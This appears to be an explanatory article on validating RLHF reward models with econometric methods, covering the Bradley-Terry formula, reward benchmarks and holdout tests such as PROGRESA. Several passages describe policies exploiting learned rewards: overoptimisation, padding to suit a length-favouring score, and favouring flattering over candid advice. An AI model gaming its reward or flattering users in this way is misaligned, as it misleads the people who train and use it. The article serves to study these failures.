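# Econometric validation tests for reward models

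## What does a reward model estimate?

A reward model is a statistical model that scores an AI system's responses. Engineers usually fit it to people's choices between pairs of responses, so that a higher score means people are more likely to prefer the response, and then train the AI system to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It became widely known in 2022 through ChatGPT, and developers have since used it to shape qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tone and tact.

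Economists were estimating preferences from choices long before that. In structural econometrics, they infer what people value from records of what they chose, such as a bus or a car, or one job over another. They then use the estimates to forecast behaviour in situations that do not exist yet. According to Koyejo, in *Human Preference Models*, the economist Daniel McFadden used such a model to predict demand for the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system before it was built. Such forecasts can be badly wrong, and econometricians have developed many tests to detect when they are. Most reward models rest on the same formula as McFadden's, so the same tests might work on them.

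### One comparison, from prompt to score

Suppose a user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. A warm response, A, sympathises, suggests a single practice run and advises picking the one or two points that matter most. A blunt response, B, tells the user to stop overthinking it, practise the slides and get some sleep. Lambert (2026) uses this pair in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to illustrate differences of style. An annotator, typically a paid contractor, reads both and picks A. The dataset records the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. The annotator gives no numerical score and usually no reason.

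To get from such records to a score, engineers take a language model (a neural network that has learned to continue text) and add a small layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and response into one number, the reward r. They then need an assumption that connects rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

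P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

The log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference between their rewards. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. A gap of 0 gives 0.50, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Adding 10 to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

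Engineers fit the model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the network weights that make the recorded choices most probable. The likelihood of a dataset is the product, over all comparisons, of the probability the model gives to the annotator's choice. In practice, engineers minimise the negative logarithm of that product, which is a sum of one penalty per comparison. With a gap of 1 in favour of A, an annotator who picks A adds a penalty of 0.31, and one who picks B adds 1.31. If a hundred annotators judged this pair and 73 of them picked A, the best-fitting gap would be log(73/27), or 0.99.

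Real datasets seldom contain a hundred judgements of one pair, so the network has to pool evidence across different prompts and responses, using whatever features of the text help to predict the choices. The pooled judgements can be far from independent. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Lambert reports that the reward model overfit when these pairs were shuffled into the data as if they were independent, so the team grouped them by prompt instead.

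### What the score is for

InstructGPT's developers trained it in three steps. First, they trained a language model on roughly 10,000 example answers so that it would respond to instructions at all. Second, they fitted a reward model to comparisons on 33,000 prompts. Third, they used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to train the policy, the AI system that produces responses. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

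Training maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving the policy away from its starting point. The penalty is there because the score is only a proxy for quality. With enough training, the score keeps rising while quality falls, which engineers call overoptimisation. Annotators make no choices at this stage, and the reward model substitutes for them on many responses that none of them has seen.

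As of 2026, developers use preference-based reward models alongside other sources of reward. When a program can check the answer, as with a mathematics problem or code that has to pass tests, they reward correctness directly. Lambert describes these verifiable rewards as the faster-moving area, and leaves style and subtler, hard-to-quantify preferences to preference training. The last training stage of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 used both, with verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and preference reward models for general requests. Developers also give language models written instructions for judging which of two responses is better. These judges cost less than human annotators, and many teams now use them to create preference data, although Lambert reports that they have tended to do worse than dedicated reward models on tests of reward models. A score fitted to a judge's verdicts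 estimates what that judge favours, which may differ from what people favour.

### Why the formula has this shape

The Bradley-Terry formula can look like a mere convenience, but it also follows from a small theory of how people choose. In a random utility model a person picks the option with the highest utility, and utility has a part that the analyst cannot observe. For the two responses, write

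U(A) = r(A) + ε(A) and U(B) = r(B) + ε(B)

where the ε terms are the unobserved parts, or shocks. Assume that the shocks are independent and follow the standard extreme-value distribution, also known as the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a shock at or below z is exp(−e⁻ᶻ). Let d be the reward gap, r(A) − r(B). The annotator chooses A whenever ε(B) is smaller than ε(A) + d.

Hold ε(A) fixed at some value z. The probability that ε(B) falls below z + d is then exp(−e⁻ᶻe⁻ᵈ). Now average over the possible values of z, weighting each by its density, e⁻ᶻexp(−e⁻ᶻ). The result is the integral, over all z, of

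e⁻ᶻ exp(−e⁻ᶻ(1 + e⁻ᵈ))

Substituting t = e⁻ᶻ turns this into the integral of exp(−t(1 + e⁻ᵈ)) from zero to infinity, which equals 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), the Bradley-Terry probability. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves more generally that with any number of options, each option's probability is its exponentiated value divided by the sum of all the options' exponentiated values. Economists call this the multinomial logit model, and machine learning researchers call it the softmax.

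The derivation shows that rewards are measured relative to the size of the shocks. A standard extreme-value shock has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so a reward gap of 1 is smaller than a typical single shock. If more careful annotators liked the responses just as much but had shocks half as large, the fitted gap would double to 2 and the choice probability would rise to 0.88. A large gap can therefore mean that people care a lot about the difference, or that they agree and pay attention.

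The shocks can be interpreted in different ways, and the interpretation affects the estimated reward. In the economic tradition, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains, the person choosing knows the shock and acts on it, and the choice looks random only to an outside observer. This fits some annotation cases, such as an annotator who dislikes exclamation marks. It fits less well when the annotator misreads a response or clicks the wrong button. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) accounts for error separately by assuming a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random, since people make some mistakes however large the reward gap. No choice probability can then exceed 0.95, and the same 73 votes out of 100 imply a reward gap of 1.13 instead of the 0.99 given by the standard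 formula.

### From commuters to robots

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 without assuming any shocks. He required only that the odds of choosing one option over another not depend on the other options available, and Rodríguez notes that the formula follows from this requirement. McFadden brought the formula into economics. He recalls in Access Magazine that he drew on Luce, L. L. Thurstone and Jacob Marschak for a practical way to put a distribution of tastes into empirical models. His working paper *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* followed in 1972. The University of Chicago's *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) credits McFadden with showing that Luce's axioms, together with one technical condition, lead to extreme-value shocks.

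These were models of single choices. In 1987 the economist John Rust extended them to decisions whose consequences unfold over time, such as when to replace a bus engine, and so founded what economists call dynamic discrete choice. The formula is the same, except that the immediate reward is replaced by the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situations the choice is expected to lead to.

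Computer scientists came to the same problem from robotics. It is easier to record good drivers than to write a reward function for driving well. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the task of inferring the reward from the recordings and called it inverse reinforcement learning. Many rewards fit any set of recordings, so researchers needed a rule for picking one. Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed the rule that became standard, which is to match the observed behaviour while keeping the choices otherwise as random as possible. Rawat and Rust report that this method, applied to the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the paths not used in the estimation.

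Ziebart's rule also gives the logit formula. Kang proves that, with suitable scaling, dynamic discrete choice and this form of inverse reinforcement learning give the same choice probabilities for the same reward. An economist would say that the driver has reasons the analyst cannot see, while a computer scientist would say that the driver is randomising. The analyst could not determine which explanation is right from any record of situations and choices.

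Christiano and colleagues moved from demonstrations to comparisons. People can recognise a good backflip by a simulated robot even if they can't control its joints well enough to perform one. So the team showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. They fitted a reward to the answers and trained the policy on it while still collecting comparisons. The policy learned the backflip from about an hour of human feedback. The team credited their formula to Bradley and Terry and to the choice rule of Luce and the psychologist Roger Shepard. RLHF for language models uses written responses instead of clips.

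Economics and reinforcement learning share a formula but have different habits. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) calls economics an inference culture, which aims to understand the world, and reinforcement learning a control culture, which aims to act in it. An econometrician with an estimated reward wants to know whether it is the right one, while an engineer is more inclined to ask whether the policy it produces performs well.

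### Structural and reduced-form models

How far one can trust an estimate outside the data depends on more than the model's formula. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, remarked that analysts could use, or misuse, the logit model without any theory of choice. Without such a theory, the model is just a curve that fits the data.

Economists distinguish reduced-form models, which summarise how behaviour varies with circumstances, from structural models, which try to recover the preferences, beliefs and constraints that produce the behaviour. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied little. An analyst with a reduced-form model would predict the effect of a tax cut from what buyers did after earlier tax changes, and would have very little data to use. Rawat and Rust describe the structural alternative, a 2022 study in which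 Kenneth Gillingham, Rust and others used choices made under the high tax to estimate what Danish households want from a car, then computed what the same households would do under other taxes. Their model predicted that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher tax on fuel, could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

The structural model can predict more because it assumes that the estimated tastes would not change when the tax did, and that the analysts had separated those tastes from everything else affecting purchases. A good fit to past purchases cannot confirm either assumption. Rawat and Rust construct a reward that fits observed behaviour perfectly but differs from the true one, so its predictions can fail when the environment changes.

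A reward model falls between the two kinds. Its form is structural, since the score represents the utility behind annotators' choices. But the usual version does not separately model what annotators believed, how long they had to read or how they understood their instructions, so anything that influenced their choices can end up in the score. In that respect it is closer to a reduced-form summary of how one group of annotators behaved in one setting. RLHF still uses it as a structural model, because training changes the responses it has to score, much as a reform changes the prices that car buyers face.

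### Three things a reward model could get right

A reward model's accuracy depends on what it is meant to predict. The least demanding target is more choices of the same kind, made by the same pool of annotators on similar prompts and responses from the same policy. An engineer can check this by setting aside a random share of the comparisons before fitting. But a model can pass this check for a poor reason, such as favoring longer responses. If annotators preferred the longer response in nine comparisons out of ten, a model that scored only length would predict nine choices in ten, and it would do about as well on the comparisons set aside.

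A harder target is to predict choices under new conditions, which economists call counterfactual prediction. Examples include new annotators, more time to check facts, or responses from a policy that has since been trained on the reward model. Training a policy on the length-scoring model would produce padded responses, and annotators choosing between two of them might well pick the shorter, contrary to the model's prediction. Christiano and colleagues encountered the general problem early on and found that collecting fresh comparisons during training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

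Recovering the intended preferences, meaning those that the designers want the AI system to serve, is a separate goal from predicting choices. Suppose annotators favour flattering advice over candid advice, however much time they have and whoever they are. A reward model that predicted this correctly under every condition would be an excellent model of annotators but the wrong reward for designers who want candour. A model that captured the designers' preferences exactly would mispredict the annotators whenever they chose flattering advice, so it would do worse on a test of predicted choices.

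Researchers can measure this last target directly in a few settings where the intended reward function is already written down. No such function exists for the panicking presenter, but Christiano and colleagues had one for the simulated robotics tasks in some of their experiments. They hid it from the learning system, trained the policy on human comparisons, and then measured how much of the hidden reward the policy earned. On some tasks it earned more than a policy trained on the hidden reward itself, and they suggest this may be because human feedback gave the learner better guidance along the way. So a learned reward can differ from the intended one and still train a policy that earns more of the intended reward than a policy trained on it directly.

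## How are reward models evaluated today, and what do the scores predict?

Engineers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, which is the share of held-out comparisons (those set aside before fitting) in which the response the annotator chose also gets the higher score. Random scores would be right half the time. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) describes accuracy as the main measure in use, and explains that it caught on largely because it can be computed from preference labels without knowing the true reward.

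Accuracy has a ceiling that is usually unknown. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a pair with a reward gap of 1 splits annotators 73 to 27, so even the true reward would predict only 73 per cent of their choices on such pairs. A score of 70 per cent could come from a nearly perfect model of noisy annotators or from a mediocre model of careful ones. To tell these cases apart, engineers could have several annotators judge each held-out pair and estimate the ceiling from how often they agree.

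Accuracy also does not depend on how far apart the scores are. Multiplying every score by ten would leave accuracy unchanged, but would raise the predicted probability for a pair at 0.73 to more than 0.9999. This difference would matter to an economist forecasting rail demand, who needs to predict the share of commuters who will take the train and cannot get it from a ranking of their options. A model is well calibrated if the responses it favours with a probability of 73 per cent win about 73 per cent of the time. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, criticises reward model benchmarks for leaving out calibration. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured it for public reward models and found that the well-calibrated ones tended to be accurate too, but the rankings by calibration and by accuracy did not fully match.

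### RewardBench 2

Accuracy figures are comparable only between models tested on the same comparisons, so researchers publish benchmarks. The first widely used one, RewardBench, appeared in 2024. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor, on which models score about 20 points lower. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of them from people's real conversations with AI systems. Most prompts come with one good response and three bad ones, and a reward model gets credit only if it scores the good one highest, so a random guess would be right 25 per cent of the time.

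Five of the six domains use this format. Factuality (475 prompts) pairs one accurate response with three that contain errors, some inserted deliberately. In focus (495), the bad responses answer a slightly different question, such as how the atomic bombings affected the environment when the user asked for the arguments for and against using the bomb. Safety (450) covers when to refuse a request. The other two are mathematics (183) and precise instruction following (160), which tests checkable instructions such as answering without the letter u.

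The sixth domain, ties, has 102 prompts with several right answers, such as a request to name one of the seven colours of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the gap between its highest- and lowest-scoring right answers. A model that scored red far above green would train a policy to answer "red" every time. Only this domain takes the size of a gap into account. The overall score weights the six domains equally, so one ties prompt counts as much as nearly five focus prompts.

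Malik and colleagues considered people's votes too subjective to use as labels. They required two language models to agree on which responses were factually accurate, used programs to check the instruction-following constraints, and verified the mathematics by hand. For safety, they dropped categories that people dispute and used a rubric on when to refuse. A high score therefore shows agreement with the benchmark makers' standards, which is closer to a test of intended preferences than to a test of predicted choices. The benchmark covers only cases where the intention is easy to write down, which excludes cases such as choosing the best reply to a panicking presenter.

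A model can score very differently on the two kinds of label. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge on response pairs with each kind. It picked the right response in 90 per cent of the RewardBench 2 pairs, but matched people's votes in 70 per cent of the pairs from another benchmark. The lower figure may reflect the judge's mistakes, disagreement among the voters, or both.

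### Picking responses and training policies

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. The policy does not change.

Malik and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores predict how well reward models choose among several responses. They used the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT to generate 16 responses to each prompt in a sample drawn from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual recall and other skills. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the response it scored highest. The reward models' benchmark scores and average test results had a Pearson correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Two features of the set-up favoured a high correlation. The reward models varied widely in quality, and it is easier to tell a good one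 from a bad one than to rank two good ones. The team also chose a fairly weak model to generate the responses, because stronger models got so many of the 16 right that the choice between responses mattered less.

Training with the reward models gave different results. The team used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the same language model on each of 17 reward models in turn. Before training, the language model averaged 54.1 across nine tests.

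| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of the policy's own lineage, with matching training prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three of the same lineage, made deliberately bad | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two of the same lineage, with different training prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
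| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

(The two result columns average different sets of tests.)

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and did best at picking responses, yet the policies trained on them barely improved. The policy trained on the top scorer, which had a benchmark score of 72.9, improved from 54.1 to 54.5. Llama Instruct and Tulu share a base model and differ only in their later training, so a reward model can be a poor match for a policy even when the two are fairly closely related. Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and the policy should share a lineage. They advise developers to use a good reward model's training recipe in their own set-up instead of downloading the finished model. The evidence for the lineage effect comes from three reward models in a single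 outside family, so it is unclear how general the effect is.

Among the nine well-matched reward models, the benchmark score hardly predicted policy performance. The best policy, at 60.7, came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. The correlation computed from the published figures was about −0.26 across the nine, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. The benchmark did identify the three bad reward models, so it is useful for catching defects even if it cannot rank decent models. Another benchmark would probably not have done better, because scores on RewardBench 2 and four other tests all correlated with one another at 0.89 or above across the 17 reward models. The PPO results may also overstate how well the reward models work, because the team reported each policy at its best point during training, which would hide any later decline.

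### Equal accuracy, unequal regret

In an earlier study, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found a loose link between reward model accuracy and policy results even among reward models trained from the same starting model. They trained ten such models, swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a different share of the training pairs for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairings. Because the true reward was itself a model, they could measure how much of it any policy earned.

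Regret is the true reward that a policy misses because its training used a substitute. Wen and colleagues estimated it from the share of the possible gain that the policy achieves:

share = [J(trained on substitute) − J(start)] / [J(trained on true reward) − J(start)]

where J is a policy's average true reward. A share of 1 means no regret, 0.75 means the policy missed a quarter of the possible gain, and a negative share means that training made it worse. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. More accurate substitutes did tend to leave less regret, but policies trained on substitutes of similar accuracy could differ a lot.

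Two reward models can have the same accuracy but perform differently in best-of-n sampling, because accuracy counts every misordered pair equally while best-of-n depends only on which response is ranked first. Suppose a policy writes four responses with true qualities of 0, 1, 2 and 9. One reward model swaps the bottom two and another swaps the top two, so each ranks five of the six pairs correctly, for an accuracy of 83 per cent. In best-of-four sampling, the first model picks the 9 and has no regret. The second picks the 2, which is worse than the average of 3 from picking at random, so its share of the possible gain is (2 − 3)/(9 − 3), or −0.17.

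The experiments fit this. For PPO, accuracy predicted regret best when the test pairs compared a high-ranking response with a middling one. For best-of-N, which optimizes less strongly, the best test pairs compared a middling response with a poor one. A standard measure of calibration barely predicted regret, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO.

Wen and colleagues also analysed a case in which accuracy would be enough. Suppose the score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with variances σᵣ² and σ². Then for every extra point of score, the true reward rises on average by a fraction d of a point, where

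d = σᵣ² / (σᵣ² + σ²)

Under these assumptions, the accuracy a determines d exactly: d = sin²(180° × (a − ½)). At an accuracy of 67 per cent, a quarter of any gain in score is real; at 75 per cent, half is; and at 90 per cent, about nine tenths is. If two reward models had the same accuracy, the same share of any gain in score would be real for both.

The real pairings did not all follow this curve. With one choice of true reward, the team could keep increasing N in best-of-N sampling with almost no loss, but with another, the true reward eventually fell for nearly every substitute. Independent normal noise cannot cause such a fall, because d is never negative. The errors must therefore have depended on the responses themselves, even though the team had swapped the labels at random.

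### Why the policy matters

A reward model that ranks responses perfectly can still provide a poor training signal. Algorithms such as PPO make a response more likely when it scores above the policy's average for that prompt, by an amount that depends on how far above it scores. If the responses the policy tends to write all get nearly the same score, these updates are small. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a reward model's scores vary little across the initial policy's responses, the true reward rises slowly. Training with a more accurate reward model can therefore improve the true reward more slowly than training with a less accurate one. Best-of-N sampling avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

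The variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward model. A reward model might separate one policy's responses clearly but give almost identical scores to another's, so different policies can need different reward models. This could partly explain why lineage mattered in the RewardBench 2 experiments.

Shang and colleagues, a team that includes Razin, go further and prove that some errors in a reward model help. In their simplified model of training, a response's logit (a number that sets its probability) initially grows at a rate equal to

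probability × (reward − average reward)

Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.2, and every other response has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The best response's logit grows at a rate of 0.016 and the mediocre one's at 0.284, more than 17 times as fast. The policy can then get stuck on the mediocre response for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response −1 would prevent this. Something similar may have happened in the robotics experiments of Christiano and colleagues, where human comparisons sometimes trained a better policy than the hidden reward did.

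Standard accuracy would penalise that helpful error. Shang and colleagues therefore tried a version that does not penalise a wrong ranking if all the rejected responses score below the policy's current average, since training is unlikely to make those responses more common. They trained four language models on each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the ground truth. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than standard accuracy did. But the correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 for every version of accuracy they tried, and in some settings it was negative.

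### Reasons, personal tastes and small samples

Some reward models write out their reasons before naming the better response, so researchers can check the reasons as well as the choice. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a user says that their presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but its stated reason is that the sympathetic reply uses bullet points. To measure how often this happens, the team had Gemini 3 Pro write reference reasons for each comparison and judge whether a reward model's reasons matched them.

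One study compared two reward models whose accuracies differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, one of the three, the first model's reasons failed to match in 40 per cent of its correct verdicts and the second's in 59 per cent. The researchers then trained the same policy with each model. The policy trained with the first kept improving, while the one trained with the second got worse on tests of its abilities even as its reward rose. Across all the reward models in the study, accuracy correlated with the trained policy's performance at 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. The share of comparisons with both the right verdict and matching reasons correlated with performance at 0.92 to 0.96.

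These correlations come from seven reward models, and the one whose policy deteriorated has a large effect on them. Without it, the published figures for the other six give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure, which checks reasons. The stricter measure still has the higher correlations, but the gap is much smaller. Two of the six were also trained with rewards for matching reasons, so the comparison partly tests that training method. The idea is promising, but a study with a few dozen reward models from different developers would test it much better.

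Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) test how well reward models account for differences between users in *Personalized RewardBench*. Each of their 2,830 pairs contains two good answers to a question, only one of which meets the needs of the person asking. The best model they tested reached 76 per cent accuracy in its strongest domain. They then used six reward models for best-of-16 sampling and for PPO, and ranked the results. The Spearman correlation between these rankings and benchmark accuracy was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. The least accurate of the six models came second in both rankings.

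Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy, mainly because two older personalised benchmarks did worse. But their correlation is based on six models, and with that few, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. They respond to concerns about sample size by noting that they measured each model's accuracy on roughly a thousand pairs per domain. This makes each accuracy figure precise but doesn't increase the number of models in the correlation.

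Scores on *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with best-of-N results, against 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The reported p-values imply a sample of about nine reward models, which is too few to show that the specialised benchmark predicts those results better. The study also measured success by how closely the selected replies resembled a counsellor's reference replies, so a good reply could score poorly if it was worded differently.

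### What accuracy on similar data cannot show

Held-out comparisons chosen by a random split have the same quirks as the training data, so a reward model that scores only length can pass the test. To catch such a shortcut before training a policy, engineers need pairs in which the shortcut and real quality favor different responses. For example, if the sympathetic responses in a dataset usually have bullet points, engineers need pairs in which the cold response has bullet points and the sympathetic one doesn't. A random split would contain few such pairs.

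The split also carries the annotators' mistakes into the held-out labels. If annotators had no time to check facts and tended to choose the more confident answer, the held-out labels would favour confidence too, and a reward model that had learned to prefer confident errors would be marked correct for choosing them. A larger held-out set would measure the model's accuracy on these labels more precisely but wouldn't reveal the problem. Verified labels, like those in RewardBench 2, help when an answer's correctness can be checked.

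Many uses of reward models require somebody to decide what counts as a good response. Gehrmann argues that reward models reflect the policies of the organisation that builds them, such as which requests to refuse, and questions whether general benchmarks can compare them. One safety prompt in RewardBench 2 asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the correct response is a refusal. If a company allowed its chatbot to give such advice, a reward model that perfectly captured the company's policy would be marked wrong on this prompt.

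## How have economists tested whether estimated preferences predict behaviour under new conditions?

Testing a reward model on a random split of the data cannot show how it will perform when conditions change. Economists face the same problem when a government asks what effect an untried subsidy would have. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Todd and Wolpin (2023) survey work that combines economic models with randomised experiments. They distinguish three ways to check a model before relying on its forecasts: whether its results are robust to other assumptions, how well it fits the data used to estimate it, and how well it forecasts held-out data.

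To check robustness, analysts change the model's assumptions and see whether the forecast changes, as the economist Edward Leamer recommended in 1983. They might give the shocks a different distribution or let families plan further ahead. If the forecast barely moves, those assumptions matter little. But all the versions may share a false assumption that nobody varied, and estimating a complicated model many times takes a lot of computing.

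To check a model's fit, analysts simulate the choices of the people in the data and compare them with the choices those people actually made. They can use a Pearson chi-square test, which squares the difference between each predicted and observed count, divides the square by the predicted count and adds up the results. A large total is evidence against the model. But analysts usually develop a model by revising earlier versions where they fitted badly, so the final model will tend to pass a test of fit whether or not it is right.

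The third check is to estimate the model on some of the data and forecast the rest. This is most demanding with a nonrandom holdout, in which the held-out data come from different conditions. A randomised experiment can provide such data. Suppose a government subsidises families in randomly chosen villages, which changes the choice those families face. An analyst can estimate the model on the unsubsidised families and forecast what the subsidised families will do. Because the villages were chosen at random, the two groups are otherwise alike on average, even in tastes that nobody measured, so a forecast error too large to be chance must come from the model.

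### A railway, a rent subsidy and a pension bonus

McFadden's team forecast how many commuters would use BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, before anyone had commuted on it. They described each existing way of getting to work by characteristics such as cost and travel time, and estimated from existing trips how much commuters cared about each characteristic. They then added rail to the model as a new combination of those characteristics. The team forecast that 6.3 per cent of commuters would take BART, while the official forecast was 15 per cent. The actual share was 6.2 per cent, though McFadden later said that they had been lucky to come so close, given the standard errors of the forecast.

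David Wise's 1985 study contains the first holdout test inside a randomised experiment that Todd and Wolpin know of. The experiment offered a rent subsidy to some low-income families, chosen at random. Wise estimated a model of housing demand on the families who were not offered the subsidy, used the model to forecast the subsidy's effect, and compared the forecast with the measured effect. Few economists ran similar tests over the next two decades.

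When there is no experiment, economists can use a change of rules for the same purpose. Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and David Wise (1992) studied a firm whose pension plan encouraged workers to stay until 55 and to leave before 65. In 1982 the firm offered workers over 55 a bonus to retire. The economists estimated several models on departures before 1982 and used them to forecast how many workers would take the bonus and leave. A structural model, in which workers compare the value of retiring now with the value of retiring later, forecast this better than a probit, a standard statistical curve for yes-or-no outcomes. The bonus was easy to include in the structural model as an increase in the value of retiring now.

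Michael Keane and Kenneth Wolpin got more mixed results in 1997. They estimated a model of young men's occupations from ages 16 to 26, then used it to forecast the occupations of those men, and of others born at about the same time, from ages 27 to 44. The structural model forecast white-collar jobs better than a nonstructural model did, but blue-collar jobs worse. A version in which the men ignored the future predicted wildly implausible later careers. But occupations follow strong trends with age, and the model had such trends built in, so models that explain behaviour quite differently could have made similar forecasts.

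In *Exploring the usefulness of a nonrandom holdout sample for model validation*, Keane and Wolpin (2007) modelled women's decisions about work, children and welfare. To test the model's forecasts of how benefits affect those decisions, they held out a US state with different welfare benefits. They concluded that this kind of holdout can help analysts choose between models and judge whether a model can forecast a large change. Holding out a random tenth of the women from every state would have taught them much less about the effect of changing the benefits.

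### Forecasting a school subsidy in Mexico

The most thorough of these tests concerns PROGRESA, a programme that the Mexican government began in 1997. It paid poor rural families whose children attended school on at least 85 per cent of days. Payments started in grade 3 and rose with each grade because older children can earn more by working. In grades 7 to 9, payments were higher for girls. Including some health and nutrition aid, families received an average of about 55 US dollars a month, roughly a quarter of their income. To measure the programme's effect, the government randomly assigned 320 of 506 villages to receive it and kept the other 186 as controls for two years.

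Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, set out to forecast that effect without using any data on families who had received the subsidy. The published version, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), describes the same method. School was free in both sets of villages before the programme, so they could not estimate the effect of a subsidy from differences in its price. But a family that sends a child to school gives up the child's potential earnings, which varied a good deal. If a child could earn 6,000 pesos a year and the government pays 2,000 for attendance, school costs the family 4,000, the same as it costs a family without the subsidy whose child could earn 4,000.

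In a simplified version of their model, the value that families put on a year of school has a normal distribution with mean α and standard deviation σ. A family sends the child if this value is greater than the child's wage, w, minus the subsidy, b. The probability of attendance is then

P(school) = Φ((α − w + b)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. To see why the wages have to vary, suppose that every child could earn 6,000 pesos and 60 per cent attended school. A mean value of 7,000 with a standard deviation of 4,000 would explain this, and so would a mean of 8,000 with a standard deviation of 8,000. The two explanations fit equally well, but under the first a subsidy of 2,000 raises attendance to 77 per cent, and under the second to 69 per cent. If some children could earn only 4,000, the analyst could look at how many of them attended and see which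 explanation was right.

Using wages in this way depends on two assumptions. First, differences in child wages must not merely reflect differences in how much families value school. Todd and Wolpin therefore used the distance from the village to the nearest city, which they assumed affected what children could earn but not how much parents wanted them in school. Second, families must treat a peso from the government like a peso from a child's job, with no added pride or shame.

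In the full model, a married couple decides each year whether to have another child, and whether each child aged 6 to 15 goes to school, stays at home or, from the age of 12, works for pay. Couples plan ahead, and each family belongs to one of three unobserved types that differ in tastes and earning power. Todd and Wolpin restricted the sample to landless households, 1,362 in control villages and 1,949 in programme villages. They estimated the model on the control families in 1997 and 1998 and on the programme families in 1997, before payments began, and held out the 1998 data on the programme families.

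Within the estimation sample, chi-square tests did not reject the model's predicted division of children between school, work and home at any age, for either sex. This is weak evidence for the model, because the two economists had chosen the form of the utility function partly by how well it fitted. The model also overestimated working children's pay, by about 10 per cent for boys and 28 per cent for girls.

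### Right about attendance, less right about the effect

Nearly all children aged 6 to 11 attended school even without the subsidy. The model predicted 97.1 per cent attendance for this age group in the subsidised villages, and the actual figures for the two sexes were 98.5 and 98.7 per cent. Older children provide a more informative test because they were much more likely to leave school.

| Children aged 12 to 15 in subsidised villages, 1998 | Predicted attendance (%) | Actual attendance (%) |
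|---|---|---|
| All girls | 74.9 | 74.4 |
| All boys | 77.1 | 76.3 |
| Girls behind in school | 72.3 | 71.4 |
| Boys behind in school | 72.9 | 71.6 |

All four forecasts were within 1.3 percentage points of actual attendance, but forecasts for narrower groups were less accurate. At ages 14 and 15, they missed by about 6 points for girls and 4 for boys, though there were only 78 girls and 121 boys. Among children who were behind in school but had finished grade 6, the model overpredicted attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys. Many of these children were deciding whether to start junior secondary school, where the subsidy was largest, so they matter a good deal for the programme's design.

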